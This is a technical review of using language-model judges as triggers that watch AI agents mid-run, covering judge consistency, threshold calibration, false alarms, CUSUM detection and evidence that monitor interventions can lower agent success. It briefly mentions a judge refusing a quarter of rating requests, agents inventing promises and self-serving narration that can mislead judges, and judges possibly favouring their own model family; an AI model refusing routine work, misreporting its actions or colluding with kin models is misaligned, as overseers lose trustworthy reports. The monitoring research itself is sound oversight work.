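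The same reasoning may explain an odd result in JudgeSense. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku 4.5 a second time through an agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, Haiku's agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement between wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The effect of rewording, measured as the gap between the two, therefore shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, although the judge had become less reliable on both measures. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring a judge inside the software that will run it.

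### How much comes from the method of scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which can mark a correct answer as wrong because its format is unexpected. It tested models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark, and results varied less between templates when a language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

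Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this experiment compared ways of scoring a model's answers, while theirs tests the judge that does the scoring. Even if judges remove the variation caused by rigid scoring, researchers still need to know how much variation the judges add.

Some apparent wording effects in judges are artefacts too. Feng and colleagues ran a control in which the prompts being compared were identical, so the true wording effect was zero. With two calls per prompt and order, the simple estimate for Qwen was still 0.041, while the corrected estimate was −0.005. In a comparison between judges, Qwen had seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 (0.025 against 0.019), but after the correction it was less sensitive (0.005 against 0.018).

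Unusable answers can also lower agreement between wordings. On the relevance task in JudgeSense, a Claude Sonnet model refused 25% of requests and gave malformed answers to another 22%, so its low agreement is weak evidence about its judgement. A trigger's code must handle such answers too, because if it treats a reply without a number as a low score, formatting failures will cause misses.

These artefacts don't explain all the rating changes. On the coherence task, Haiku gave no refusals or malformed answers and gave almost identical ratings on repeated runs, yet it changed a fifth of its ratings when the wording changed.

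### Judge models that make different mistakes

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten models as judges. They tested 120 designs for rating text, combining each model with three levels of prompt detail and four scales. They used each design to rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, then compared the results with average ratings from 10 to 15 people. Rating text is closer to a trigger's task than choosing between two answers, though these texts were single sentences.

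Average bias was small, at 0.11 points on a 1–7 scale, or less than 0.2 points on a 0–10 scale. But ratings of individual sentences, converted to the 0–10 scale, typically differed from the human average by 0.6 points for sentiment and 1.0 for toxicity, which is enough to change a decision near the threshold.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model is the largest source of variation, but the toxicity ratings are a partial exception. The table shows how much changing only one choice shifted the average bias on a 1–7 scale.

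| What changed | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Most of the effect of rating scale on toxicity scores came from one scale, running from −3 to 3, on which judges rated sentences as more toxic than they were. The researchers suggest that judges treated zero as "neutral" when it was only the midpoint. Without that scale, the effect of rating scale falls from 0.19 to 0.07, well below the effect of the judge model.

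No judge was best in every test. Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three for sentiment on the two seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on a scale from 0 to 100. A judge that does well in a published ranking may therefore do poorly with another team's prompt and scale.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the same models judge, yes or no, whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct. The models could see the right answer and were similarly accurate, but they made different kinds of mistakes. In the table, a lenient error means accepting a wrong answer and a strict error means rejecting a right one. The counts come from 3,600 verdicts per model, and the split into lenient and strict errors follows from the published percentages.

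| Judge | Accuracy | Lenient errors | Strict errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 78 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 105 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 |

Haiku and Sonnet made 133 errors each, but Haiku rejected about twice as many right answers as Sonnet did. If two such judges were used as triggers, one would miss more cases and the other would raise more false alarms, even though their accuracy was the same. The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because for 553 of the 600 questions the researchers treated the verdict of at least 90% of the judge designs as correct. A mistake that nearly all judges shared would therefore not be counted as an error.

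AgentJudgeBench reports a similar difference between judges on a three-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B agreed on only about 70% of ratings when they could see a reference answer. The most common disagreement, at 18% of all ratings, was a 1 from Claude and a 0.5 from GPT-OSS. A threshold between those two values would give very different results with the two judges.

A threshold is therefore specific to the judge, prompt and scale it was set for. If a designer moves the detector puzzle's prompt from Haiku to another model and keeps the threshold at 6, the balance between misses and false alarms may change even if the new judge is more accurate. A designer who keeps a set of labelled excerpts can rescore them after any such change.

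Combining different models can reduce bias that repeated calls to one model would preserve. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, averaging three models with the same prompt and scale reduced bias by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. When the prompts and scales could differ too, the reductions were 37% and 35%. But different models can make the same mistakes. In AgentJudgeBench, a panel of all six judges did no better on hard tasks than the best single judge.

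### The agent's account of events

The agent writes much of what a judge reads. A message may record an action and its result, but also an interpretation, such as "the rule must have changed, so I'll start again". If the agent is wrong and the judge accepts its interpretation, the trigger can fire for a change that never happened. If the agent writes that everything is working as expected, the judge may miss a real change. The detector puzzle may have been especially prone to these errors, because shortening a long message could remove the action and leave only the agent's reasoning.

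Mohammadi's larger yes/no judge missed most of the invented promises even though it was given every step. It may have accepted the agent's claims as true in this way, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

Text that provides no evidence can also affect ratings. Verma and colleagues gave some judges a reference answer from a different task. On tasks of medium difficulty, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the program was 92.1% without a reference and 86.4% with either the right reference or the wrong one. QwQ-32B's agreement stayed at about 92% in all three cases. The result suggests that judges differ in how well they ignore irrelevant text, though a reference answer is not the same as an agent's commentary.

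It is an open question whether reflective-sounding phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" change a trigger's score. JudgeSense, AgentJudgeBench, Feng et al. and Vaugrante et al. did not test this. The direction of any effect is hard to guess, because a judge given the condition "the agent is stuck" could read such a phrase as a sign of either confusion or recovery.

Findings about length are also hard to apply to a trigger. Earlier research found that judges often prefer longer answers. People do too, and the longer response won about 70% of usable comparisons in the human votes that JudgeSense draws on. But as Vaugrante and Hagendorff point out, most research on judges' biases has asked which of two answers is better. A trigger has no second answer to compare. A long explanation from the agent might raise the score by mentioning the condition more often, or lower it by making the relevant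 event harder to find.

Ratings provide some evidence on whether judges favour their own model family. In AgentJudgeBench, GPT-5.4 and a program both scored tool calls from GPT-5.4 and four other models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ratings of its own calls averaged 0.012 above the program's scores, within the range for the other models (−0.024 to +0.034). On the order of the calls, however, its ratings of itself were 0.172 above the program's, compared with at most 0.008 above for any other model. GPT-5.4 may favour the order it would have chosen. But the program marks down harmless changes of order, so the higher ratings could be right.

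Gemini 3.7 Flash's lenient verdicts in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study raise the same question of favouritism, because another Gemini model wrote all the answers. Without answers from other models to compare, the experiment can't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash favours related models or is lenient with every model.

In the detector puzzle, the judge and the agent were both Claude models. Favouritism would matter most for a condition that describes a fault, such as "the agent is stuck in an ineffective pattern", because a judge that favoured the agent would score the condition too low and miss cases. It should matter less for the rule-change condition, which describes an event in the puzzle. A designer can check for this bias by having judges from two model families score the same labelled excerpts and comparing their misses.

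### Testing and rewriting a condition

A paraphrase test shows how much a trigger depends on its wording. The designer words the same condition in three or four ways and runs each version several times on the same labelled excerpts, including many that score near the threshold. The repeated runs show how much of the disagreement between versions is noise.

Recording which version fires on each excerpt helps show how wording biases the score. Suppose that, out of 60 excerpts, versions A and B both fire on 12, only A fires on 7, and only B fires on 1. Version A produces higher scores, and the labels show whether its 7 extra firings are correct. Agreement between versions isn't enough to show that they are correct, because a judge can make the same mistake under every wording.

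If the trigger already makes five calls per check, the designer can use five wordings once each instead of one wording five times. Suppose wording and random variation each add a variance of 1 to the score. Averaging five calls with one wording leaves a variance of 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, while averaging five independent wordings leaves (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4. The gain will be smaller if the wordings share a bias. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, combining three levels of prompt detail reduced bias less than combining three models.

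Each condition should also describe only one observable fact. For example, "the rule has stopped working and the agent is confused" can be split into "an arrangement that lit the detector at least twice has since failed to light it" and "the agent has repeated that arrangement since the failure". The judge checks each statement separately, and ordinary code combines the answers. The designer can then see which statement the judge gets wrong.

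Verma and colleagues found that more explicit questions sometimes helped. Qwen3-32B agreed with the program 4.8 to 6.5 points more often when the prompt defined each measure and explained how to score it than when it made a general request. With another judge and a weaker agent, the explicit prompt raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones.

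Extra detail can also make a judge stricter. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's yes/no task, accuracy was almost the same with the most detailed prompts (96.0%) as with the simplest (96.6%), but the share of errors that were lenient fell from 81% to 52%. A designer who adds definitions or examples to a condition should therefore recheck the threshold.

For conditions about events, the judge can read a log instead of the agent's messages. In the detector puzzle, the log could list the objects on the detector and whether it lit up after each action. The judge would see that A and B worked at steps 4, 6 and 7 and failed at step 15, without reading the agent's theory about why. The log is also shorter than the messages, so the same number of tokens can cover more steps.

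Some conditions can't be judged without the agent's own words, such as "the agent's latest edit does not address the cause it identified earlier". For these, the prompt can separate the agent's claims from the recorded actions and results, and label each. To test whether tone affects the score, the designer can make two copies of an excerpt with identical actions and stated facts, then rewrite the commentary to sound confident in one and doubtful in the other. If the scores differ consistently over many pairs, the judge is responding to tone.

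## Choosing the threshold when the check is repeated

A lower threshold catches more of the cases that need a message, but it also causes more false alarms, so the best setting depends on what each error costs. Suppose that a message gains B when the condition holds and does harm H when it doesn't, both compared with staying silent. If p is the probability that the condition holds, firing is worthwhile when the expected gain is at least as large as the expected harm:

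p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p ≥ H / (H + B)

If B is three times H, the trigger should fire at any probability of 25% or more. At exactly 25%, three in four messages are needless, and their combined harm equals the benefit of the one that is needed.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used this reasoning to decide when software should interrupt a person. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft system that read each e-mail a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz gave a value to each of the four outcomes (acting or waiting, with help wanted or not) and found the threshold probability at which acting and waiting were equally good. This threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption is then more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry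 and would lose more by not getting help.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the same kind of threshold for any two-way decision with unequal costs. Multiplying all the costs by the same number doesn't change the threshold, so a designer only has to judge how many needless messages would cancel out the benefit of one useful message. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For a trigger, this mistake could mean counting a correct firing as +3 and a miss as −3. This counts the same gain twice, which doubles B and lowers the cutoff from 25% to 14%.

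The rule assumes the message helps. If B is zero, as it may have been for the randomness notice in the detector puzzle, no threshold makes a trigger worth running.

Horvitz added a third option, asking the user before acting. The equivalent for an agent is a milder message, such as "check whether your last result fits the rule" instead of "the rule has changed". Suppose the full notice gains 3 if the rule has changed and loses 1 if it hasn't, while the milder one gains 2 or loses 0.25. Silence is then best when the probability of a change is below 11%, the milder message between 11% and 43%, and the full notice above 43%.

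### From a score to a probability

To compare a score of 6 with a cutoff of 25%, we need to know how often the condition holds when the score is 6. The table below shows the results each threshold would give over the 100 checks in the earlier reliability table, with the net gain in units of H.

| Threshold | Correct firings | False alarms | Net gain if B = 3H | Net gain if B = 10H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
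| 1 | 10 | 90 | −60 | +10 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | −10 | +60 |
| 5 | 9 | 21 | +6 | +69 |
| 7 | 8 | 12 | +12 | +68 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | +10 | +45 |

When B is three times H, the best threshold is 7, because that is the lowest score at which the condition holds at least 25% of the time (30% here). A designer who read 25% as 2.5 out of 10 would set the threshold at 3, and the messages would do more harm than good. A threshold of 6, which the detector puzzle uses for every condition, would give the same result as 7 here, but only because this judge never returns a 6.

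The minimum precision applies to the checks at the lowest score that fires, not to the average across all firings. At a threshold of 5, the checks that scored exactly 5 were right only 10% of the time, even though the trigger's overall precision of 30% looks good enough. Raising the threshold to exclude them doubles the net gain.

### Rare conditions

Suppose a trigger has a sensitivity of 90% and fires in 5% of the checks where the condition doesn't hold. Its precision depends heavily on how common the condition is.

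| Condition holds in | Correct firings per 1,000 checks | False alarms per 1,000 checks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of checks | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 5% of checks | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 20% of checks | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 50% of checks | 450 | 25 | 95% |

The last row shows how testing a judge on equal numbers of positive and negative excerpts can mislead designers. The judge looks excellent in that test, but if the condition holds at 5% of checks in real runs, about half of its firings will be wrong.

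Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when the condition becomes rarer or more common. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

Suppose 80% of the excerpts that scored 7 in the balanced test set were positive. The base odds were 1 to 1 there but are 1 to 19 in real runs, so the odds for a score of 7 fall from 4/1 to 4/19. That is a probability of 17%, which is below a 25% cutoff instead of far above it. The correction assumes that positive and negative excerpts otherwise look the same in both settings, which may not be true of examples that a designer wrote or picked by hand.

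### Many chances for a false alarm

A trigger that runs at every step has many chances to be wrong. If each check has a false-alarm probability p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a trigger checked 65 times has a 48% chance of at least one. The rule-change trigger can be checked roughly that many times in a full-length run. Four such triggers would have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm between them. Keeping the chance at 10% for one trigger would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.16% per check.

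Real checks are not independent, because successive excerpts share most of their text. If a misleading message stays in view for five checks, the judge may misread it five times. If errors always came in such groups of five, 65 checks would be equivalent to 13 independent ones, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a run would fall from 48% to 12%. Errors can also concentrate in certain runs, such as those where the task's vocabulary resembles the condition's. The formula therefore tends to overestimate how many runs have a false alarm and underestimate how many more false alarms follow the first.

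It is safer to count false alarms per run, as Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) do in *E-valuator*. Their method uses scores from a judge or trained model that rates an agent's progress, and a false alarm is any alarm in a run that would have succeeded. They record the most alarming value reached in each successful run and set the threshold from these maxima. A run sets off an alarm only if its maximum passes the threshold, so the method needs no assumption about how the scores within a run are related. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance. The monitor missed its 5% target for false alarms when its thresholds were calibrated on separate windows of data, but met the target on both engine datasets when they were calibrated on whole trajectories.

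### Limits on firing

Allowing one firing per run caps the number of false alarms, but a false alarm can then use up the only message. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent checks, a trigger whose condition first holds at check 40 has a 32% chance of having fired already. The cost rule should therefore count the loss from a needless message as roughly H + qB instead of H, where q is the chance that the trigger would otherwise fire correctly later in the run. With B at three times H and q at 50%, the cutoff rises from 25% to 45%. It falls again towards the end of the run, as a later correct firing becomes less likely.

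The effect of a single message may also fade. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a diagnosis of their earlier failure at the start of a new attempt and measured how long they followed it. Agents were still following the guidance in 99% of 173 attempts immediately afterwards, in 71% at step 5 and in fewer than half at step 13. This measure can only fall, because it counts an attempt as lost after one violation, but the result suggests that one message is not always enough for a long run.

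A cool-down period allows repeated messages but spaces them out. With a pause of ten checks after each firing, a trigger can fire at most six times in 65 checks, and a cluster of errors usually produces one message instead of several. But a cool-down doesn't help much if the score rises and stays high, as the simulated frustration score did in the runs that Modgil replayed. On the 56-action run, where the score crossed 0.7 at action 15, a cool-down of ten actions would still have allowed four messages. In these runs, a higher threshold would only have delayed the first firing.

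Separate on and off levels deal with this case. The trigger fires when the score reaches 7, say, and can't fire again until the score has dropped below 4. It would have fired once on the 56-action run. The gap between the levels also prevents repeated firings when a score wavers between 6 and 7. But if the agent ignores the message and the condition persists, the agent never gets a reminder. A designer can combine the two designs by allowing one more message if the score is still high after a long cool-down.

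Requiring a minimum number of steps before the first check lowers the chance of a false alarm only slightly. Skipping the first 10 of 75 checks, for example, reduces it from 53% to 48%. The minimum helps more if false alarms are concentrated early in the run, when the agent has done too little for the judge to assess.

Ordinary code can cut the number of checks much further. The evaluation software in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) has a guard against agents that keep submitting the same answer. Only after three submissions with no other work between them does it call a judge, GPT-4o-mini, to check whether the answers are equivalent. If a similar rule reduced 65 checks to five, a 1% false-alarm rate per check would mean about a 5% chance of a false alarm per run.

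AgentTether combines several of these limits. It reminds the agent about unfinished corrections only after at least five steps and five tool calls, and at most three times per run. Another part of the system uses text similarity instead of a prompted judge to measure how far an action has drifted from the agent's task. The drift threshold is 0.35 for destructive actions and 0.55 for actions that only gather information. The lower threshold for destructive actions fits the cost rule, because stopping a wrong deletion is more beneficial than stopping a wrong search.

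### Waiting for a second high score

Another way to reduce false alarms is to fire only after two high scores in a row. If false high scores are independent and occur in 1% of checks, the probability of getting two in a row somewhere in 65 checks is about 0.6%, compared with 48% for a single one. Waiting for a second high score also delays the trigger. The table shows how many checks the trigger needs on average once the condition holds, for a judge that detects it in 90% of checks and one that detects it in 50%.

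| High scores needed | Chance of a false alarm in 65 checks | Average wait, 90% judge | Average wait, 50% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 1.1 checks | 2 checks |
| Two in a row | 0.6% | 2.3 checks | 6 checks |
| Three in a row | 0.006% | 3.7 checks | 14 checks |

With a weak judge, the agent may well finish before the message arrives.

The gain is also smaller when excerpts overlap. If half of all false high scores are followed by another because the misleading message is still in the excerpt, requiring two high scores in a row removes only about half of the false alarms. The second check is more informative if most of the excerpt has changed or if a different judge model makes it.

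A moving average has a similar effect. AgentTether smooths some of its drift scores so that each new score counts for 30% and the previous average for 70%. If a judge scoring from 0 to 10 had been giving 2s and then gave a 9, the average would rise only to 4.1. Two more 9s would raise it to 5.6 and then 6.6, so a threshold of 6 would trigger a prompt only on the third 9.

Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection: data arrive one at a time, and an alarm should follow soon after a change but rarely before it. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954. As *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) defines it, the method keeps a running total S:

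S_new = max(0, S_old + Z)

Z is the logarithm of how many times more likely the latest observation is after the change than before it. The alarm sounds when S reaches a level h, and a higher h means fewer false alarms but slower detection of a real change.

The invented judge gives a 9 in 50% of checks where the condition holds and in 5.6% of the others. A 9 is therefore nine times as likely when the condition holds, and its Z is ln 9, or 2.2. By the same calculation, a 7 adds 1.35 to the total, a 5 adds nothing, and a 3 subtracts 0.75. A 1 never occurred when the condition held, so it resets the total to zero. With h at 3, the trigger fires after two 9s, after a 9 and a 7, or after three 7s. It also fires on 9, 3, 9, whereas a rule requiring two high scores in a row would not. But adding the Z values treats each score as new evidence, so the total rises too fast when excerpts overlap, and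 the designer should set h using whole runs rather than theory.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) applied CUSUM to an agent that operates a computer. It used measurements such as the number of tokens written, changes on the screen and phrases like "not working" instead of a judge. It subtracted a constant at every step so that ordinary fluctuations didn't accumulate. With the threshold set for false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs, the measured false-alarm rate was 6.6%. The alarm caught 42.3% of failing runs, a median of 31 steps before they ended.

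An alarm that accumulates evidence over repeated checks can also be very slow. The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks a set of coded rules at every step of a coding run, such as whether the agent has repeated a failed action. The evidence rises slightly at each step where a rule applies and falls by about four times as much at each step where none does. With the published settings, it can't reach the alarm level before step 73, even if a rule applies at every step. This caution makes sense because the alarm stops the run. A mistaken message does less harm than a mistaken stop, so a trigger that only sends a message can act sooner.

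### Several conditions at once

When several conditions reach their thresholds at the same check, choosing the highest score is reasonable only if a given score means the same thing for every condition. Suppose that rule change scores 7 and randomness scores 8, but labelled runs show that these scores are right 30% and 20% of the time. If B is three times H for both messages, the expected gain, in units of H, is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 = +0.2 for the rule-change notice and 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 for the randomness notice. Only the rule-change notice should be sent, even though its score is lower. A designer can calculate pB − (1 − p)H for each condition, where p is the probability that the score is right, and send the message with the highest positive value.

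A fixed order of priority is simpler. *Language hooks* (de Mijolla, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used one for three triggers that monitored GPT-3.5 as it wrote an answer sentence by sentence. In order of priority, the triggers looked up facts, told the model to guess if it had refused to answer, and corrected arithmetic. This order gave the model any available facts before it had to guess, and left arithmetic until the facts were settled. Each trigger could run at most once between sentences, which prevented endless loops.

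### What threshold sweeps show

De Mijolla and colleagues also tested how much the thresholds mattered. A small model called curie acted as the judge, and the score was the log-probability it gave to a phrase such as "contains mathematics". After looking at a handful of sentences, the researchers had originally set the threshold at −0.14 for the calculator (a probability of 87%) and −25 for the fact search (about one in 70 billion). Both thresholds worked, so the raw scores for the calculator and the fact search were clearly not comparable.

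On questions that mixed arithmetic with facts, the calculator's scores formed two clear groups, because a sentence either contains a calculation or does not. Any threshold between the groups gives nearly the same decisions. The fact-search scores formed a continuum, because no sharp line separates sentences that need outside information from those that don't, so any cutoff divides similar cases.

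Raising the thresholds so that the triggers fired less often lowered accuracy towards the level without tools. Lowering them did no harm, even when the fact search ran on more than 99% of sentences. The cost rule explains this because H was close to zero, apart from the extra computation. The calculator leaves correct sums unchanged, and the fact search keeps the original sentence unless the rewritten one cites a source. A fixed message to an agent has no such safeguard, so sending it often may do more harm.

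Raising the threshold helped only up to a point in *Stop Going in Circles* (2026). Its system, LoopRoute, lets a cheap agent work alone until a counter in ordinary code detects repetition, then hands control to a language model for two steps. On 20 tasks from each of three benchmarks, LoopRoute solved as many tasks with a threshold of 2 as with a threshold of 1, and made 17.2% fewer requests to the language model. With a threshold of 3, it solved fewer tasks and made more requests on all three benchmarks.

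The benefit of tolerating more false alarms depends on how informative the signal is. When Kumar and colleagues raised the permitted false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%, the share of failures caught rose from 41% to 56%. For an alarm based only on the number of tokens, that share rose from 34% to 38%.

A coarse score can leave no usable threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set thresholds for trained monitors that sort an agent's progress into a limited number of risk states, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of runs. Of the 48 monitors, 25 never raised an alarm in testing, because successful runs had reached the highest risk state so often that any threshold low enough to raise an alarm would have exceeded the 10% limit. The same can happen with a judge that uses only a few of the numbers from 0 to 10. If it gives at least one 10 in 15% of the runs where the condition never holds, no threshold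 on single scores can meet a 10% target, though a rule requiring two high scores might.

### Setting and freezing a threshold

The designer first collects runs with the trigger in shadow mode, where the judge scores every check but the system sends no messages. Once an agent has received a message, its later steps no longer show what would have happened under a different threshold. People then label whether and when the condition held in each run. The designer splits the data by run, and preferably by task, into one part for developing the wording and the firing rule, one for choosing the threshold, and one for the final test.

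For the threshold, the most useful runs are those in which the condition never held. Suppose the designer has 59 of them and sets the threshold just above the highest score in any. If the true false-alarm rate were above 5% of runs, the chance that all 59 would stay below the threshold would be less than 0.95^59, which is just under 5%. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%. In general, the minimum number of runs in Sadhuka and colleagues' method is

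n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. For a 10% limit, 29 runs are enough. With more runs the threshold can be lower, because a few may exceed it: with 100 runs and a 10% limit, up to four can.

A threshold that meets the limit may still have low sensitivity, so the designer has to measure sensitivity on runs where the condition did hold, along with how late the message would have arrived. The threshold may also have no effect on which scores trigger a message. *TwinCheck* (2026), a system that can replace one of an agent's actions per run, set its threshold to the higher of 0.5 and a value just above the highest score in any successful calibration run. The highest score in all 17 successful runs was 0, so the threshold was 0.5, and it excluded no nonzero scores because these were all at least 0.5 by design.

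After choosing the threshold, the designer freezes it along with the judge model, prompt, excerpt format and firing rule, then tests the whole set-up on new runs. A judge that agrees well with people at one cutoff may not do so at another, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dear Algo*, a study of Meta's feed-recommendation system.

Testing a fixed alarm rule on new data can reveal failures that did not appear during calibration. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a monitor that reads a model's internal activations. The upper confidence limit for its false-alarm rate was 8.9% on the calibration data, but it raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases in testing. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases must have differed from the calibration cases. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers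 developed alarm rules for gradual drift on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without drift.

The test needs enough successful runs to give a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues learned their rules from 180 coding runs and tested them on another 120, but only 22 of the test runs were successful. The monitor stopped three of those 22, so the measured false-alarm rate is 13.6%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The monitor also stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs.

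A threshold that adjusts itself during use to keep the trigger firing at a steady rate can hide a gradual change. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows this in simulations. A sudden fault four times the size of the normal noise caused a burst of alarms before the threshold adapted to it. A gradual fault that grew to twice the size of the sudden one never produced a clear rise in alarms, because the threshold rose with it. A self-adjusting trigger could miss an agent that slowly gets more stuck in the same way. With a frozen threshold, the designer can still see the number of firings rise, and can label some of the new runs to find out whether the agent or the judge has changed.

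## Whether the injected message helps the agent

The cost rule for choosing a threshold assumes that a message helps the agent when the condition holds. This assumption is worth testing because Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that letting their monitor intervene made agents solve fewer tasks in most tests, even though the monitor predicted failures accurately.

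### An accurate critic that lowered success

The researchers' monitor, which they call a critic, was a classifier trained to return a probability of failure, rather than a prompted judge with a 0–10 scale. They fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, labelling each step by whether its run succeeded. On tasks it had not seen in training, the critic distinguished steps in failing runs from steps in successful ones with an AUROC of 0.94. Critics with 14 billion parameters did no better.

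When the probability of failure passed 0.6, the system intervened in one of two ways. "Rollback" undid the agent's last action and let it try again. "Append" kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider. Append is closer to a scored trigger, although its message includes no description of the problem. Agents had 15 actions per task and could receive up to three interventions.

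Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents on 100 questions that require combining several facts (HotPotQA), 30 research and tool-use tasks (GAIA) and 202 simulated household tasks (ALFWorld). They ran both kinds of intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones. The last column gives the range over these four versions.

| Benchmark | Agent | Solved without intervention | Solved with intervention |
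|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

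On HotPotQA, MiniMax lost between 25 and 30 points, while GLM lost four at most. With raw probabilities, GLM received 2.5 interventions per task and MiniMax 2.8, which is too small a gap to explain the difference. But the share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. An intervention made it change its approach, the new approach set off further interventions, and it ran out of actions. A limit higher than 15 actions might therefore have reduced the loss.

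The best gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on the household tasks (p = 0.014). This is weak evidence because the test was one-sided and the researchers' own correction for comparing four versions requires a p-value below 0.0125 for the best one. The result narrowly misses that threshold, unless 0.014 already includes the correction. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as a sign of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate.

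### Recoveries, disruptions and the break-even point

Suppose an agent attempts each task once without interventions and once with them. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without interventions, r the recovery rate (the share of those failures that are rescued) and d the disruption rate (the share of the successes that are spoiled). Interventions then add p × r to the success rate and take away (1 − p) × d:

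change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The change is positive when p × r is larger than (1 − p) × d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (r + d) > d, or

p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. An agent that fails less often than this does better without the interventions.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning on a monitor. In their pilot with Qwen on 50 household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the break-even point was 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. Qwen failed 89% of the tasks, and the interventions raised its success rate by 4.7 points. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, Qwen failed 42 times without interventions. The interventions rescued 7 of those runs and spoiled 11 of the 58 that had succeeded, so the success rate fell by four points. In this set, r was 17%, d was 19% and the break-even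 point was 53%.

The formula is an accounting identity, so it is always correct for the runs used to measure r and d. How well it predicts later results depends on how closely the later tasks resemble the pilot. On the full set of household tasks, rollback gained 1.1 or 2.1 points, less than half its gain in the pilot. The pilot was also small. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs in which Qwen succeeded 16 times without interventions and lost nine of those successes with them. With so few cases, the true disruption rate could plausibly be between 30% and 80%, which would put the break-even point between 71% and 87%.

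Some of the paper's other rates are unreliable. Its totals for HotPotQA and GAIA show 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, which would be a large gain, yet GLM's success rate did not rise in any version on either benchmark. The text reports 7.3 disruptions per recovery for MiniMax, but the appendix's rates (35% and 12%) give a ratio of 2.9. A designer can use the pilot method but would need to measure new rates.

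### What better timing and wording could change

The researchers tried six thresholds for the critic, using rollback with Qwen on HotPotQA, and none did better than leaving the agent alone. The highest-scoring threshold, 0.7, solved 54% of the questions, against 57% without interventions. These results don't show which threshold is best, because 0.6 scored 51% in this test and 54.7% in the main experiment, a larger gap than the two or three points between 0.7 and the settings on either side.

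Qwen solved 49% of the questions when the system rolled back random steps as often as the critic would have, and 51% when the critic chose the steps at a threshold of 0.6. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent at all. The critic may still have had a small advantage, since the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more.

All of the disruptions occurred on tasks that the agent would otherwise have finished within its first two steps. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" or a Westerner. Qwen correctly answered "gweilo" at once without interventions, but with three interventions it returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling and failed.

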